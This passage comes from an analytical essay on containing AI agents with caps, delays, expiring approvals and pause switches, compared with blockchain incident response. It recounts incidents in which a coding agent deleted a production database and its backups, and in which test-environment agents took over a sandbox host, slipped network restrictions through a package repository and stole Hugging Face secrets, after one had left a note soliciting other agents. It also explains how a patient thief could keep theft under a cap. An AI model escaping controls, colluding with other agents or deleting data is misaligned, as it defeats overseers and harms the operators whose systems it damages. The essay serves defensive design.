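A spending cap doesn't require anyone to judge consent. If an agent can spend at most $20,000 before a person looks, the loss can't exceed $20,000, whether the cause is a thief, a misunderstanding or a bug. If the allowance refills, the bound given earlier for bridges applies unchanged. The bank or payment service has to track the spending, and all the agents have to share one allowance, because 1,200 agents with separate limits of $1,000 could together spend $1.2 million.

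Caps are less effective against copying data. A program can count how many customer records an agent reads, but a single password may be worth more than all of them.

A lender's cap may badly hurt honest users when it blocks a withdrawal or a liquidation. A company that caps its own agent mostly delays its own work, and an invoice can usually wait a few hours, so the company can set tighter limits than a lender could. This judgement is based on the on-chain arithmetic and would need testing at a real company.

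Railway's API used to delete data at once because customers' automated scripts relied on commands taking effect immediately, as Abdelwahab explains. Its new 48-hour delay works because Railway can hide the data without deleting it. Other actions have no such intermediate state. Tallam classifies actions as fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and requires explicit permission for irreversible ones. Sending an email is irreversible, so any delay has to come before the harness sends it.

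Approvals should also expire, as the theft from Drift showed. In Tallam's design, every permission has an end date, and an agent that hands a task to another can't pass on broader or longer permissions than its own. Suppose a manager allows an agent to spend $5,000 within an hour, and the agent delegates the job after 50 minutes. The second agent can spend at most $5,000, and only in the remaining ten minutes. If both agents can spend the $5,000, they could spend $10,000 in total, so the payment service has to count their spending together.

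An approval's end date doesn't help if the circumstances change sooner. The results from PostgreSQL suggest tying each approval to the facts the person relied on. If someone approves deleting an empty test database and another program then fills it with customer records, the approval should lapse, even if only a minute has passed.

### One switch, many copies

Validators keep identical copies of a contract's state, so a pause applies to everyone once it is in a block. Copies of an agent don't share state this way. After its alert in July, OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down the last version of the models involved.

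The copies may still depend on the same services. If every payment has to go through one gateway, pausing it stops payments by all copies of the agent, including copies nobody knows about, but doesn't stop their other actions. An operator can give a program permission in advance to pause the gateway, as Parallel did with its contracts, and the pause doesn't have to wait for a block.

Claude Code already has a simple circuit breaker. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. If it is running without a user, it ends the process. This shows that such a rule is practical, but not how much harm it prevents.

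The two thresholds give very different results over 10,000 calls. If each call independently had probability *p* of a false alarm, we would expect roughly 10,000 × *p*³ runs of three false alarms a day. A rate of 0.4% would cause one false stop in about four years, 5.05% would cause about one a day, and 16.5% about 45 a day. The real number would be higher, because after a refusal an agent often tries something similar.

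The limit of 20 refusals would cause more trouble. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that runs all day in one session reaches 20 false alarms after 5,000 calls, so it would stop twice a day for no reason. For long sessions, the operator should count refusals per thousand calls instead.

A smart contract cannot react to being paused, but an agent may try to work around the pause to finish its task. The pause switch should therefore be in a service that the agent needs and cannot change.

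Freezes by outside services avoid this difficulty. A bank can refuse a payment without any access to the agent, and Hugging Face could cut off agents whose operator it didn't know. But these freezes have the same weakness as those on-chain, where Circle froze only a few of the transfers from Drift. The service has to learn of the problem and decide to act before the money leaves.

### What depends on a public ledger

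An agent's planned actions don't appear in a public queue like the mempool, so outsiders can't watch for attacks on strangers the way BlockSec did for Saddle Finance. The agent's operator, however, can examine and hold each tool call without competing against anyone. But if the agent starts a script that sends its own commands, those commands may never pass through the harness, much as a privately submitted transaction never appears in the mempool.

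Front-running has no real counterpart for AI agents. It can rescue tokens because only one party can take them, but a defender who copies a customer database before a thief does hasn't stopped the thief from copying it too. A defender who finds a leaked password can revoke it before the thief uses it, but only with the cooperation of the service that issued it, whereas BackRunner could act without the protocol's help.

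Atomic reversal works only within a single system. PostgreSQL can undo every change in a transaction if the last one fails a check, but it can't recall a bank transfer or an email that the agent sent along the way. Tallam proposes recording an undo action for each step and running those actions if something goes wrong. For an order, the harness might release the reserved stock and request a refund. This may fail if the supplier refuses, and it becomes harder if other agents have already acted on the order. Cronos faced the same limit when it rewound its ledger but could not recover the funds on Ethereum.

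### A design for 10,000 calls a day

Suppose the wholesaler from the earlier example replaces its agent with one that maintains its database and pays its suppliers. The agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day, and its 250 payments average $800. The call numbers, caps and delays below are illustrative, but the times for the checks come from the tests above.

| Action | Calls a day | Check, and the time it adds | Cap | Delay | False alarms a day |
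|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read records | 7,000 | Rules, under 0.01 s | 2,000 customer records an hour | None | 20 |
| Edit one record | 2,700 | Condition inside the write, 0.0002 s | 500 edits an hour | None, but the database keeps the old version for 172,800 s | 8 |
| Pay a known supplier | 250 | Rules and a model, 1.6 s | $20,000 at first, refilling at $10,000 an hour | 600 s before the payment leaves | 13 |
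| Change many records at once | 40 | Rules and a model, 1.6 s | 5,000 records per call | None, but the database keeps the old version for 172,800 s | 2 |
| Delete a table or backup, or change a supplier's bank details | 10 | A person, whose approval expires after 900 s | 10 a day | 172,800 s in which to cancel | None, but 10 requests for approval |

The network lets the agent connect only to the database and the payment gateway. If a checker breaks down, the harness holds the call for a person instead of letting it through, as Yang's checker does. If the agent exceeds a cap or meets three refusals in a row, a program pauses the relevant service for that agent within about a second. It also cancels the agent's waiting payments and pages someone. The agent can still read records, unless it exceeded the cap on reading.

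The 0.28% false-alarm rate for the rules comes from the Trace2Inv test of on-chain rules, so applying it to agents is an analogy. The model's 5.05% rate comes from Safety Sentry and was measured on agents. With the model checking only 290 of the 10,000 calls, these rates give an estimated total of just over 40 false alarms a day, compared with about 500 if it checked every call. The limit also cuts the waiting from 4.4 hours to less than eight minutes.

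The harness returns the rules' 28 false alarms to the agent, which can usually try again. The model's 15 false alarms and the ten requests for approval go to a person, who has to make about 25 decisions a day. If the wholesaler's systems are as unfamiliar to the model as the email service was to Safety Sentry, the model's false alarms rise to about 48 and the person has to make about 58 decisions a day. After 50 requests, Anthropic's testers rejected only one dangerous command in 20, although their requests came within a single session. The wholesaler should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its own data before relying on the person.

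Suppose a forged email again leads the agent to replace every supplier's bank details with a thief's. The change needs a person's approval and can't take effect for two days, so payments keep going to the real suppliers. If the thief gets past that safeguard, the agent starts ordering an $800 payment every ten seconds. The orders exhaust the cap after about 260 seconds. The program then pauses the gateway and cancels the orders 340 seconds before the first payment would have left, so the thief gets nothing even if the model approved every payment.

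The result depends on both the cap and the delay. Without the delay, about $20,700 would have left before the pause. Without the automatic pause, payments would start to leave after 600 seconds, and the cap would only limit their number. The pause also has to cancel payments already waiting, or they will leave on schedule while people believe the danger has passed.

A patient thief could do better by having the agent send one false payment of $800 an hour, which would stay within the cap and cost the wholesaler $19,200 a day. Only the check on bank details, the model or a supplier asking about a missing payment would reveal the theft. A tighter cap would not help much, because the false payments look like ordinary business.

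### The two incidents under this design

At PocketOS, the network rule would have blocked the agent's connection to the hosting company. That rule suits an agent that only maintains records and pays invoices, but a coding agent may need to reach the hosting company for its normal work. If so, the model would have to catch the deletion command. Anthropic says its check should block an agent from searching for other credentials after a login fails, but the miss rates are too high to rely on the check to protect a database.

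The last safeguard, a 48-hour window for undoing a deletion, doesn't depend on detecting the deletion before it happens. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. With the window in place, the outage would probably have lasted only as long as it took to notice the deletion and restore the data. The wholesaler can't create this protection itself. It has to choose a host that enforces the delay on every route to the data and doesn't let the agent's token turn the delay off.

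The July attack is a much harder test. OpenAI had network restrictions too, but its test environment needed a package repository so that agents could install software. According to *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), agents gained full control on 9 July of the machine that hosted one of the sandboxes, and used the repository to get around the restrictions. An agent with that much control might also disable any check on the same machine. The design helps only if the checks, caps and pause run on systems the agents can't reach and the agents can't escape through the permitted services.

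The agents took 76.5 hours to get from the internet to Hugging Face's secrets. If an alarm had gone off in the first three days, a pause would have been fast enough whether a program applied it within a second or a person applied it within 30 minutes. OpenAI could have applied the pause at its own inference service, which all the agents needed, instead of looking for each one.

The first warning came even earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026). That was 60 days before the breach, slightly longer than the attacker's preparations at Parallel. Few people would have stopped a test over such a note, and a rule that did so would raise many false alarms. The security alert of 27 June was a much better opportunity to stop the run, but under this design a person with the same information could again let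 it continue.

Hugging Face could have used some of these mechanisms without OpenAI's help. The agents found working credentials on the public internet. If those credentials had expired after an hour, they would probably have been useless by the time an agent found them. The agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software, so they might have found another way in. A cap on how many secrets one server could read might then have slowed them down and alerted someone. The delay on deletions would not have affected the copying of data, which included four private code repositories.
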